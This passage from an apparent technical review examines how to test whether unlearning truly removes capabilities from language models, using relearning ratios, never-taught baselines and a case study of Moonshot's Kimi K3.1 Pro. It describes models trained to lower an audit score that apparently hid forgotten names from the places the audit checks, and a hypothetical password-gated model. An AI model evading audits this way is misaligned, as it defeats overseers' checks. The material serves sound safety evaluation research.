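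*TULIP* (2026) raises an objection to experiments of this kind. If the receiving network has already learned the fact, its own later layers may supply the answer, so success doesn't prove that the copied activations contained it. Lee and colleagues' comparison with a never-taught donor reduces this problem but may not remove it, because the unlearned donor might still identify the person in a form that the receiving network could use to look up the answer. *TULIP* avoids the ambiguity by copying activations into a model that never learned the fact. From a certain layer onwards, which varies by token, such a model reads the answer out just as well.

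The same problem affects Jang's restoration test on image classifiers. The test takes the features associated with the forgotten class from the original classifier and uses them to change the unlearned one:

$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{unlearned}} + 10\,(h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{unlearned}})$$

If a feature is 3 in the original and 1 in the unlearned classifier, the test sets it to 21. The test therefore supplies greatly amplified information from a model that knows the class. A high score shows that the later layers can still turn those features into the right label, but not that the unlearned classifier still computes them. A method that resets whole layers scored 0%, which Jang takes as a sign of deletion, but resetting could also produce that score by leaving the later layers unable to use the features.

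The classifier retrained without the forgotten class, birds, never labelled birds correctly on its own, but with the copied features it did so up to 99.6% of the time. It had started from a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, and Jang concludes that features useful for recognising birds had survived from that stage. That is plausible, but because a classifier fine-tuned without birds can score high on this test, a high score alone can't show that an unlearning method merely suppressed the class. Whether this classifier counts as never having been taught birds depends on whether pretraining is included.

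## Relearning tests and the model that never knew

The amount of training a model needs in a relearning test means little without a baseline, because a model that never had the capability might learn it just as fast. A model that was never taught the capability can serve as that baseline. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, name the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with earlier tests of this kind.

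### The relearning ratio

Suppose researchers give a treated model and a never-taught model the same training and count the tokens each needs to reach the same score. The *relearning ratio* is

$$R = \frac{\text{tokens the never-taught model needs}}{\text{tokens the treated model needs}}.$$

If R is near 1, the treated model had no measurable head start. A large R means the model retained something useful for learning the capability. In Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, R was about 7 for the RMU model. R can also fall below 1, for instance if unlearning damaged a model so much that it learns everything more slowly.

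R does not show whether an unlearned model kept the facts or only related knowledge that makes them easier to relearn. For individual facts, changing the test's design can distinguish between these possibilities.

### Testing on facts that the retraining left out

If researchers retrain a model on forgotten facts and then ask about the same facts, a right answer may come from the retraining. Deeb and Roger avoided this by splitting the forgotten facts at random, retraining on one part and testing on the held-out part. The facts must be independent, so that learning the date of one event doesn't help with the date of another. Retraining then can't teach the model the held-out answers. But if unlearning placed a shared block on all the facts, retraining on some of them can remove it and bring back the held-out answers too.

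Their standard for removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the true answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, which is zero when neither quantity tells you anything about the other. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, a model that had properly unlearned the date should have ended up with weights that did not predictably differ. High accuracy on held-out facts rules this out, while accuracy near chance only makes it plausible.

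Deeb and Roger mainly tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Three of their datasets covered things it had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. For a fourth they fine-tuned the model on random birthdays of invented people. Each run used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They unlearned the facts with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, at settings that cost no more than 5% of the accuracy on retained material, and calculated

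$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did not help much. With RMU on the event dates, held-out accuracy still recovered well at a setting that had reduced accuracy on retained material to 25%.

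The questions had four options, so guessing gives a recovery rate well above zero. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 72%, the recovery rate would be 0.90, but the unlearned model would have regained only 47 of the 55 points above chance, a fraction of 0.85. Correcting for chance matters little for the pretrained facts but a good deal for the birthdays, where the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Held-out accuracy for those two methods must therefore have been below 35% as well. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same kind of retraining, and the margin of error was about 5 points, so the test showed little or no trace of the birthdays after unlearning with those two methods.

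This result reversed an earlier one. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger (2024) explains that the first version of the dataset gave some names two different birthdays, and that the information seemed recoverable until the researchers fixed the error. Roger concludes that unlearning may look more reliable on facts added by fine-tuning than it is on facts from pretraining, but notes that the evidence comes from one dataset. TOFU's invented authors and Kaleem's invented birthplaces were also added by fine-tuning, although Kaleem's held-out relearning scores suggested that something remained.

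Deeb and Roger checked whether the test could find hidden birthdays by training birthdays into the lower half of the network and then unlearning them with only the upper half free to change. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. This recovery makes the negative result for ordinary unlearning more credible. The test could still miss facts that were each hidden in a separate part of the network, because unblocking some would not unblock the rest. The test is also hard to apply to a capability such as programming, which doesn't divide neatly into independent facts.

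### What a model learns without being taught

Marosi and Antal studied skills rather than facts. In their main experiment, they trained chess models to predict the moves in game records, except for replies to check, which occur in about 7% of positions. These replies stayed in the input but provided no training signal. They later restored the signal and counted the tokens each model needed before it gave legal replies a total probability of 0.6.

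From the most advanced checkpoint of each run, this took at most 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens that a network of the same size needed from random weights. These figures exclude 50 steps spent rebuilding the optimiser's running averages, which were not saved in the checkpoints. Those steps contained none of the withheld signal, but including them raises the figures to between 3.1% and 7.5%.

Relearning took so little training because the models had already learned most of what the skill requires. In positions where the player was in check, a 64-million-parameter model without the signal put 48% of its probability on illegal moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for an ordinary model. But among the legal replies, its top-ranked move matched the player's actual move in 64% of positions, against 68% for the ordinary model and 30% by chance. The model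 without the signal mainly lacked the rule that a player must deal with a check. Once the signal returned, probability moved from illegal replies to legal ones, and the ranking among the legal ones hardly changed.

The models could have learned some of this from replies to check in their training games. Models trained only on games without checks had no such examples. At the first check of an unfamiliar game, they still ranked the move the player made first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for ordinary models.

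A model with a low score can be even better prepared to learn a capability. Chemists write molecules as strings of characters in which a pair of matching digits marks the closing of a ring. A model trained without the signal for closing digits gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two optimiser steps after the signal returned, the probability was 0.36. Across 207 runs that began near the lowest possible score, the starting score predicted which of two runs needed less training only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

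General progress was a much better guide. Marosi and Antal measured it by *background loss*, the prediction error on everything except the withheld skill. Let $q^*$ be the score to be reached and $q$ the score of an ordinary model of the same size at the same background loss. The *logit distance* is

$$x = \ln\frac{q^*}{1-q^*} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

When $x$ is negative, an ordinary model at that stage already exceeds the target score. For chess, the cost as a fraction of the tokens needed from random weights was then roughly

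$$\text{cost} \approx 10^{-0.53 + 1.12x}.$$

Suppose the target is 0.6 and an ordinary model at the same stage scores 0.8. Then $x$ is −0.98 and the training needed is about 2.4%. If the ordinary model scores 0.9, $x$ is −1.79 and the training needed falls to about 0.3%. Each one-unit drop in $x$ reduced the training needed by a factor of about ten in chess and web text and about four in molecular strings. R can therefore be wrong by a large factor if the never-taught model used to calculate it is generally better or worse than the treated one.

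### A control rule of equal difficulty

Marosi and Antal tested whether a trained network just learns any new rule quickly. They made a false rule by applying one fixed shuffle of the move labels to every reply to check. The true and shuffled rules are equally predictable, and a network starting from random weights needed the same number of tokens to learn either, to within 6%. From the same chess checkpoints, however, the shuffled rule took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the true one. Training on the rest of the game had prepared the models for the true rule in particular.

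It had also made them faster learners in general. In one set of runs, learning the true rule took 0.23% to 0.78% of the tokens needed from random weights. The shuffled rule took 12 to 16.6 times as many tokens as the true rule, or very roughly 3% to 13% of the number needed from random weights, so a trained network needed far fewer tokens than a new one even to learn an arbitrary rule.

The pattern also appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on web text without the learning signal for countries' capitals. Starting from its last checkpoint, learning a shuffled assignment of capitals took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true one, compared with 1.3 times when starting from random weights. This is harder to explain than the chess result, since no general principle links France to Paris. But the model's input still included sentences containing the capitals, and other text must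 have linked many of the countries to their capitals.

Completing a skill also required little change to the weights. Training one 64-million-parameter chess model to answer check changed its weights by 1.5% of their overall size. When Marosi and Antal added that change to later checkpoints of the same run, without further training, the probability of a legal reply rose to between 58% and 65%. So a small weight change during relearning does not prove that the model already had the skill.

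### Removed skills and skills never taught

Marosi and Antal compared removing a skill from chess models with never teaching it. They took models that could respond to check and removed that skill in four ways: continued training without the signal for 8 million tokens, the same for 64 million tokens, gradient ascent, and a method like RMU. They paired each treated model with one of the same size and similar background loss that had never been taught the skill.

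Removal usually left some of the skill, so the comparison started both models from equal scores. If a treated model began at 0.4, the count of the never-taught model's tokens started only when that model had also reached 0.4. Measured this way, R was between 5 and 20, depending on the removal method.

Stronger evidence came when the researchers trained the gradient-ascent models further on ordinary positions, still without the signal for replies to check. Within 12 steps, the models put 81% to 91% of the relevant probability on legal escapes rather than moves that left the king in danger. Models that had never been taught the skill shifted by less than 3 percentage points. The skill must therefore have survived the unlearning.

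For molecular strings, R was between 4 and 11, but the treated models recovered in one to three optimiser steps, so each ratio is accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 at best. For subject-verb agreement in web text, R was only 0.8 to 2.7.

In the web-text test, the treated models still gave the correct verb form 61% to 74% of the probability when choosing between singular and plural, compared with 50% or 51% for never-taught models, so the result does not show successful removal. Starting the count from equal scores leaves this advantage out of R. A ratio near 1 can therefore mean that the skill was never properly suppressed, and anyone who reports R from equal starting scores should report those scores too.

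Given these results, fast relearning without comparison to a never-taught model, as in the recovery of pruned networks, doesn't establish that anything specific survived. If a skill takes 100 million tokens to learn from random weights, 2 million for a never-taught model and 200,000 for a treated one, the treated model learns it 500 times faster than a new network. General training accounts for a factor of 50, and only the remaining factor of 10 comes from having had the skill before.

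A capability that has left no trace can still be easy to regain. In the same example, the never-taught model needs only 2% of the original training. Marosi and Antal removed astronomy, the programming language Rust or Chinese from the training text of 12 models with up to 300 million parameters. When they restored the text, 11 of the models closed half of the accuracy gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the domain tokens that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

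### Removing the data before training

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Rathi and Radford, measures both R and the absolute cost for medical knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered the training text in three ways. The first dropped every document that a classifier labelled as medical. The second skipped medical tokens when computing the loss, and the third replaced them with a placeholder so that the model never read them.

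Filtering greatly reduced medical ability. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the compute. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and showed no noticeable loss on most other subjects.

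Rathi and Radford then trained the filtered models, and a model unlearned with RMU, on medical text until each matched the unfiltered model. The RMU model began with a much higher loss than the filtered ones but caught up first. At the largest size, R was 3 against the model trained with medical tokens left out of the loss, between the earlier figures of 1.5 for filtered documents and 13 for placeholders.

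A document filter leaves medical sentences in documents about other things, so the resulting model is still trained on some medicine. Even small leaks matter. Chess models that had kept 3% of the training signal for replies to check later needed only a quarter as much training as models that had kept none. The difference between 3 and 13 suggests that reading medical tokens, without being trained to predict them, cut the training needed for relearning by a factor of about four. Marosi and Antal's chess models had also read the withheld replies, which may partly explain why they needed so little training to relearn them.

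Larger filtered models were further behind ordinary models on medical text but needed a smaller share of their original training to catch up. Marosi and Antal put that share below 0.2% in Rathi and Radford's experiments. They attribute both trends to general improvement in models, which widens ordinary models' lead on the skill but also makes models without it better prepared to learn it.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

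*Distillation* trains one network, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to separate a model's behaviour from the history of its weights. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another model, the never-taught one, on English only. They trained two students to imitate the never-taught model on both languages. One student started from the weights of the model that knew Korean, and the other started from random weights.

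Both students matched the teacher almost perfectly. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student built on the old weights learned it quickly, while the other learned about as slowly as the teacher. This happened at every learning rate they tried. A second experiment, with multiplication and division as the skills to forget, gave the same result. Matching the outputs of a never-taught model almost exactly therefore doesn't guarantee an R near 1.

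In practice a developer has no never-taught model to imitate. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore unlearned the capability by ordinary methods and distilled the result into a student network with random weights. The student relearned the capability much more slowly than the unlearned teacher, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a never-taught model. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that the teacher suppresses completely doesn't reach it, but the method works less well when suppression is incomplete. In arithmetic, distillation helped less after RMU, which had left 6.8% accuracy on the forgotten operations and only 62% on the retained ones.

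Training a student from random weights is expensive. A cheaper version starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old network survives. Distillation then repairs the damage. Raising $\alpha$ made relearning slower and the repair more costly. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data at 60% to 80% of the compute.

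The evidence is weaker for a realistic model. With Gemma-2-2B and questions related to biological and cyber weapons, the method slowed relearning but lowered general exam performance by 4.88% on average. Some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as was used to pretrain it.

### Forecasting recovery without retraining

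Relearning tests take a lot of compute because each model needs many training runs. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict the results with less compute, using 398 published models that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors. Their score, J-Access, counts how often a forgotten author's name ranks among the ten most likely tokens in the middle and later layers when the model does not output it. They read those layers with a refinement of the logit lens that approximates what the remaining layers would do. They scaled the score so that a model never taught about the forgotten authors gets 0 and the original model gets 1.

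The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above the never-taught level. The researchers then retrained a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave a never-taught model the same training to subtract the effect of ordinary learning. Models with higher scores tended to recover in fewer steps (a rank correlation of −0.70) and to recover more answers (0.35).

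The forecast is less useful than the first of those figures suggests. Among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting, the ones a developer would consider releasing, the score's correlation with recovered answers was only 0.18. The score also couldn't predict which facts would return, since its planned form had an AUROC of 0.504, no better than chance. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a shared route to many facts, so the overall state of that route matters more than traces of any one fact.

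They also trained models to lower the score. It fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of held-out answers recovered after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. Lee, Kim and Jo's measure, which tests erasure by copying activations, barely changed. The models had apparently learned to keep the names out of the places the audit checks. A forecast like this can help researchers choose which models to retrain first, provided the models have not been trained to lower the score.

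### When the capability does not return

A failed attempt at relearning can mean that nothing remained, or that the attempt was too weak. The training budget is the obvious limit, and its effect depends on what the researchers measure. When Marosi and Antal returned ordinary text to their 7-billion-parameter model with little Rust, its accuracy in predicting Rust terms closed half of the gap after 9.4 million tokens and three-quarters after 40 million. Its ability to write programs that compile followed a different course:

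| Tokens after the text returned | Programs that compile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6% |
| 31.5 million | 16.3% |
| 126 million | 20.0% |
| 252 million | 28.5% |
| 500 million | 37.4% |

A test of working programs that stopped at 126 million tokens would have found almost no recovery.

The choice of retraining data can matter just as much. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn the full names of some TOFU authors, then compared two sets of retraining data. One contained other questions about the same authors, and the other asked for different authors' full names in the same wording as the original questions. At one stage of unlearning by gradient ascent, the first set produced no recovery even after many steps, although its questions included the unlearned names. The second set restored the names after a few steps. A researcher who had tried only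 the first set, which was seemingly more relevant, would have reported that the knowledge was gone.

Yoon and colleagues also found that recovery can peak partway through retraining and then decline, so measuring only at the end may miss the peak. Earlier comparisons had used a fixed number of passes through datasets of different sizes, which meant more updates for the larger datasets. When the researchers instead trained on each dataset for the same number of steps and used the best score from each run, most of the apparent advantage of closely related text disappeared.

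The result of a relearning test also depends on the learning rate, especially for methods designed to make fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by one such method, RepNoise. After a wider search over training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got from fine-tuning the original model. Taking the best of many runs makes recovery more likely, so the never-taught model needs the same search. Roger also describes a hypothetical model that resists all fine-tuning and reveals a fact only in response to a password. Retraining would not expose the fact, even though it would be in the weights.

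The conclusion can also depend on whether the budget is measured in steps or tokens. In the chess experiments that took at least 25 steps, cutting the batch size to a quarter multiplied the number of tokens needed by 1.1 to 1.65, but the number of steps by 4.3 to 6.6.

A negative result may also stop holding after further training. Marosi and Antal restored the signal for capitals at six points in the training of two 7-billion-parameter models. From the three earliest points, neither model reached the target score within 592 million tokens, more than a third of what an ordinary model had needed from random weights. From the last point, the models needed only 30 million and 18 million tokens. They had trained only on other material between these points, so a developer who tested an early checkpoint and then kept training would have to test again.

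## Which evidence supports which claim of removal

"The capability is gone" can stand for at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What could refute it | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed system will not show the capability | One prompt, tool or series of attempts that brings it out | A determined search that fails on this system but succeeds on the untreated one |
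| This part of the network carries it | The capability survives ablation of the part and its likely backups, or the ablation harms everything else as much | A selective loss that appears with several replacement values |
| The activations no longer encode it | A probe or copying test that finds more than it does in a never-taught model | Several such tests that find nothing extra at any layer, though they do detect suppression |
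| It is no cheaper to regain than for a never-taught model | A relearning ratio R well above 1 | R near 1 with several kinds of retraining data and several random seeds |
| Nobody can regain it within budget B | One successful run that costs less than B | A wide search over data, methods and settings that fails within B |

All of these except the claim about location are claims of absence. One successful test refutes such a claim, but a failed test supports it only if the same test would have succeeded on a model that had the capability. The easiest way to check this is to run the test on the untreated model.

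Kaleem describes a bug that this check exposes, and that would have looked like forgetting if he had tested only unlearned models. An early version of his code ran prompts in batches and padded the shorter ones on the left, which shifted the words' positions in GPT-2's input. The model that had learned every birthplace then recalled only 38% of those it was later meant to forget. For one prompt, it gave the right city a probability of 2% in a padded batch and 99.9% when the prompt ran alone.

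Budget claims are especially sensitive to the choice of retraining data. In another experiment by Yoon and colleagues, retraining on text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material restored that material almost completely after about 24 steps, while retraining on text phrased like the test questions had a much weaker effect.

Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. For example, Kaleem's RMU model passed the probe test but failed the relearning test. But some evidence against one claim also refutes the others. If the deployed model shows a capability, its activations must encode whatever the behaviour requires, and no training is needed to regain it. It therefore makes sense to test behaviour first, which also takes the least effort.

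### What a developer should have to show

If people can use a model only through an interface, and can't read its activations or change its weights, a capability that never appears is effectively absent for them. The provider can also watch for misuse and fix whatever gets through. Most evaluations of unlearning implicitly rely on this behavioural standard. But access may not be so limited. Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model could restore what the provider suppressed, and thieves can steal weights. The standard also doesn't satisfy someone who asked the developer to delete their personal data, not merely to stop the model from repeating it.

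Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain them, so the obvious standard for removal is that it withstands retraining. Deeb and Roger, Shilov and colleagues, and Lee, Foote and colleagues all test removal this way. The main difficulty is that even complete removal may not meet this standard, because general training can make a skill easy to learn even for a model that never had it. Resistance to retraining is still worth measuring, because some attackers lack the data or the expertise for even a modest amount of training.

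Yang and Yeung aim for equivalence to a never-taught model, which is also the goal in much privacy research. This standard covers both a forgotten answer that is too likely and one that over-suppression has made too unlikely. But their own results show how hard it is to apply. When they rebuilt the never-taught model with the same data, the scores of individual facts shifted, and the 90th percentile of the shifts was 0.93 nats, or a factor of 2.5 in probability. Across model families, the 90th percentile ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats. The target is therefore a range of never-taught models rather than a single one.

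The never-taught model also took a certification test with fixed thresholds. To pass, a model had to show no sign of the forgotten facts, lose at most 0.5 nats on the retained ones, and return close to the original model when retrained on what it had forgotten. The never-taught model passed in only 1 of 45 cases. The thresholds were stricter than the models' ordinary performance. Even the original model failed the retention threshold in 41 cases, although it had learned the retained facts and lost none of them. An evaluator who demands equivalence should therefore train several never-taught models, measure how much they differ, and set the tolerance from that.

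Other researchers doubt that removal is a useful goal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing the influence of training data from suppressing outputs, and warns that conflating the two causes confusion about what unlearning can do for privacy, copyright and safety. A model can produce an unwanted output without having trained on any example of it. For example, if a model knows that two sisters were born in the same town and that one was born in Oslo, deleting the other's birthplace achieves little because the model can work it out.

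Critics of unlearning extend this argument to dangerous capabilities. Someone who writes secure code has to understand how attackers break insecure code, so removing knowledge of attacks would damage defence too. This objection is serious, but how much good and bad uses overlap varies. Rathi and Radford's filters, for example, removed much medical ability with little loss in other subjects. The objection is also weak against deleting private data, since few other abilities depend on knowing one person's address.

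The right standard depends on why the developer is removing something. Equivalence is a sensible goal for personal data. For a dangerous capability in published weights, it is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a suppressed capability that takes 100 million tokens of training to regain is safer than an absent one that takes 2 million to learn.

### A worked case with invented numbers

Suppose a developer treats a model so that its score on a four-choice test of a hazardous subject falls from 70% to 26%. Guessing would give 25%. If the test has 400 questions, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the model may be guessing or may still know a little. The developer then trains a never-taught model on the subject until it scores 60%, which takes 2.2 million tokens, and gives the treated model the same training. Here are two possible results:

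| | Treated model needs 0.2 million tokens | Treated model needs 2.0 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning ratio R | 11 | 1.1 |
| Head start over the never-taught model | Large | None visible |
| Back at 60% within 1 million tokens? | Yes | No |
| Back at 60% within 5 million tokens? | Yes | Yes |

Two more never-taught models, trained from other random seeds, might need 1.9 and 2.5 million tokens. R would then range from 9.5 to 12.5 if the treated model needs 0.2 million tokens, and from 0.95 to 1.25 if it needs 2.0 million. The higher range would clearly show that the treated model retained something, while the lower range would show no head start beyond the variation between seeds.

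The capability is easy to teach in both cases. With R at 1.1, a developer could truthfully report that the treated model is no easier to teach than one that never knew the subject, but anyone with the weights and a modest collection of text could still teach it the capability.

An ablation can add to either result if it targets whatever might be blocking the answers. Disabling the capability's original site in the treated model won't help, because the model is already close to guessing and its score can barely fall further. Suppose the developer compares the model before and after treatment and finds a few MLP neurons that now oppose the right answers. Ablating them involves no training, so if the score jumps from 26% to 60%, the knowledge must have survived the treatment. With R at 11, this would explain the head start. With R at 1.1, it would overturn the favourable result, because the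 retraining had evidently failed to reach a capability that was still in the network. If the score stays at 26%, the developer can conclude little in either case, since the block may be somewhere else or spread over many parts.

The developer can also ablate the original site after retraining. Suppose disabling ten attention heads cut the untreated model's score from 70% to 30%, and the loss passed the usual controls for selectivity and replacement values. The developer then disables the same heads in the treated model after retraining has brought its score back to 60%. With R at 11, a fall to 30% would suggest that retraining restored the old route, while a score of 58% would suggest that the recovered capability uses a different one.

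With R at 1.1, a fall to 30% would be weaker evidence that anything had survived, because a model learning the subject for the first time might build the skill in those heads too. Ablating the same heads in the retrained never-taught model would settle this, but only if the two models branched from the same checkpoint, since otherwise heads in the same position may have different functions.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

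In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro after trying to keep some hacking ability out of the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more *post-training*, the stage after pretraining that improves how a model carries out tasks. According to the company's account, as summarised in Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced this to security content in the general data for mid-training, an intermediate stage, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

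The company measured the effect on its own set of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports four scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
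|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without the security data | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the security data | 90.5% |

The scores of 90.5% and 81% come from two versions of the model, the first trained on unfiltered data and the second on filtered data. The difference estimates what the removed data would have added, so it would be misleading to describe it as a fall in one model's score. Measured from K3's 33.3%, the filtered training produced 83% of the gain that the unfiltered training did.

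Even the 9.5-point difference may be mostly chance. All four scores are what a test of 21 tasks would give, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 of them solved. The test might instead have a multiple of 21 tasks, but if it has 21, the filtered version of K3.1 Pro, trained without the security data, failed four and the unfiltered version failed two. If each failure were equally likely to come from either version, a split at least that uneven would occur 69% of the time.

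The claim that the deployed system will not show the capability is false here, and Moonshot does not make it. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that an outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, scored K3.1 Pro at 95% on the hacking test CyberGym-E2E-AA, up from 58% for K3. The claim about activations is also false, because a model that writes working exploits must encode what it needs to write them. Moonshot's comparison is not evidence about which part of the network carries the skill, because filtering data involves no ablation.

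The comparison also cannot support the claim about a never-taught model. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks before the filtered training began, so the released model started with some of the skill. Moonshot's comparison model was not a never-taught model either, because it received the data that the released model did not.

The budget claim is the most important of the five here, because anyone can download the weights from Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. An attacker who does so gets a model that scores 81% without any further training. The two scores don't show how much security data it would take to raise the model to 90.5%, but Marosi and Antal's results suggest that a model with this much general coding experience would need little. Moonshot could measure the amount by fine-tuning the released model on the data it removed.

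An attacker could also make more attempts. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, six attempts instead of three would raise the released model's score to 96% and the unfiltered version's to 99%, shrinking the gap to under three points. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the gap might close more slowly.

Moonshot's comparison can support a narrower claim, that training without the security data left the model somewhat weaker at hacking than training with it would have. Whether it supports even that claim depends on how many tasks the test contains. Few developers publish such a comparison, and Maier is right to value it.

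According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is a claim about how much danger the release adds to what is already available, so the relevant evidence is a comparison with other models. The choice of test also matters, because K3.1 Pro trails DeepSeek's model on Moonshot's test but leads a version of that model by 64% to 57% on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index.

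The case also gives some support to the critics who think good and bad uses rely on the same abilities. Hacking performance more than doubled during training, even though Moonshot had removed the security data. General coding practice may have taught the model to hack, or it may have helped the model use security knowledge that K3 already had. Either way, to prevent most of the gain, Moonshot would have had to filter out much of the coding practice too, or start filtering earlier in training.

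### When a never-taught model costs too much

If a model learned something in pretraining, making a never-taught version means repeating pretraining without the forget set, and each new forget set needs another run. Kaleem considers this too expensive for large models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, 400 times as many as the largest models for which Marosi and Antal trained a never-taught version. If the material arrives late in training, only the later stages need repeating, which costs much less. Moonshot's comparison version shows that a company can train a model of this size both with and without some data if the data enters after pretraining.

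Small models can sometimes stand in for a large never-taught one. Marosi and Antal trained models on different fractions of the training signal for a skill and compared them at the same background loss. If $f$ is the fraction that a filter leaves in, the odds of a right answer should be

$$\text{odds}(f) = f\,\text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\,\text{odds}(0),$$

where odds(1) belongs to an ordinary model and odds(0) to a never-taught one. For example, suppose the ordinary model is right with a probability of 90%, which is odds of 9, and the never-taught model with a probability of 50%, which is odds of 1. A model that kept a tenth of the signal should then have odds of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, or a probability of 64%.

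The formula worked well for replies to check in chess and for countries' capitals in a 7-billion-parameter model. It did worse on other skills. For one skill in an artificial language of brackets, it was off by 1.7 logits, a factor of more than five in the odds, until the researchers fitted it to that skill.

They also measured how much later a skill appears in small models when most of its signal is missing, and added that delay to the training curve of an ordinary large model. Using models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, they predicted the delays of six skills at 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.058 nats of background loss. A developer already has the ordinary model's curve, so most of the extra compute goes to the small models. But nobody has shown that the method still works at a few trillion parameters.

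A small proxy can estimate only the never-taught model's term in R. To find out what unlearning left in a particular large model, the developer still has to retrain that model. Errors in the proxy's estimate also carry over to R. In Marosi and Antal's formula, the amount of training needed to learn a skill depends on the logit distance, and an error of 0.3 in that distance changes the predicted amount about twofold. An R of 11 would still be convincing after such an error, but an R of 1.1 would be indistinguishable from one of 2.

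With planted facts, a developer doesn't need a second large model. Before training, the developer invents two matched sets of facts and puts only one into the training data. After unlearning that set, the developer retrains the model on both and compares how fast it learns each. The same network learns both sets, so its general ability and any damage from unlearning are the same for both, which avoids the hardest part of matching two separate models.

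*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind in a model that keeps learning from a stream of text. The two sets of facts matched in their subjects, possible answers, wording and amount of training, and differed only in whether the model had seen the fact stated. In every run, the model relearned the facts it had seen faster than it learned the others, with an average advantage of 0.177 nats. The experiment also included questions for which the model had first learned a wrong answer. If practice with a question were enough to speed up relearning, those questions would show an advantage too.

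Yang and Yeung used a test that needs no retraining. They reworded each fact and measured how much its loss differed between the unlearned model and the model before it had learned any of the facts. They then ranked the facts the model was meant to forget, along with invented facts never taught to any model, by this difference. If the facts it was meant to forget clustered at the low end, the model retained some information about them.

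The number of facts limits what such a ranking can show. With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ never-taught ones, even the most incriminating order arises by chance with probability

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}.$$

With four of each, the smallest possible probability is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. But Yang and Yeung compared up to 20 unlearned models at a time, and to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, they required a probability of 0.25% or less for the worst model to fail. No model could therefore have failed, however much it remembered, and none of the 820 did. With 16 never-taught facts, the smallest possible probability fell to 1 in 4,845, and 498 models failed. Adding these facts took little extra work, since the researchers only had to run the models on them.

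The original model failed the test in all 45 cases, and the never-taught model passed in 44. But passing was much weaker evidence than failing, because only 28% of the 322 unlearned models that passed were equivalent to a never-taught model within the normal variation between retrainings.

A large suppressed model takes fairly little compute to make, unlike a large model that was never taught the planted facts. The developer can freeze the lower layers of the existing model and train the rest to unlearn the facts, as Kaleem did with small models. If a test can't detect the facts in this suppressed model, its failure to find them in the properly unlearned model is weak evidence that they are gone.

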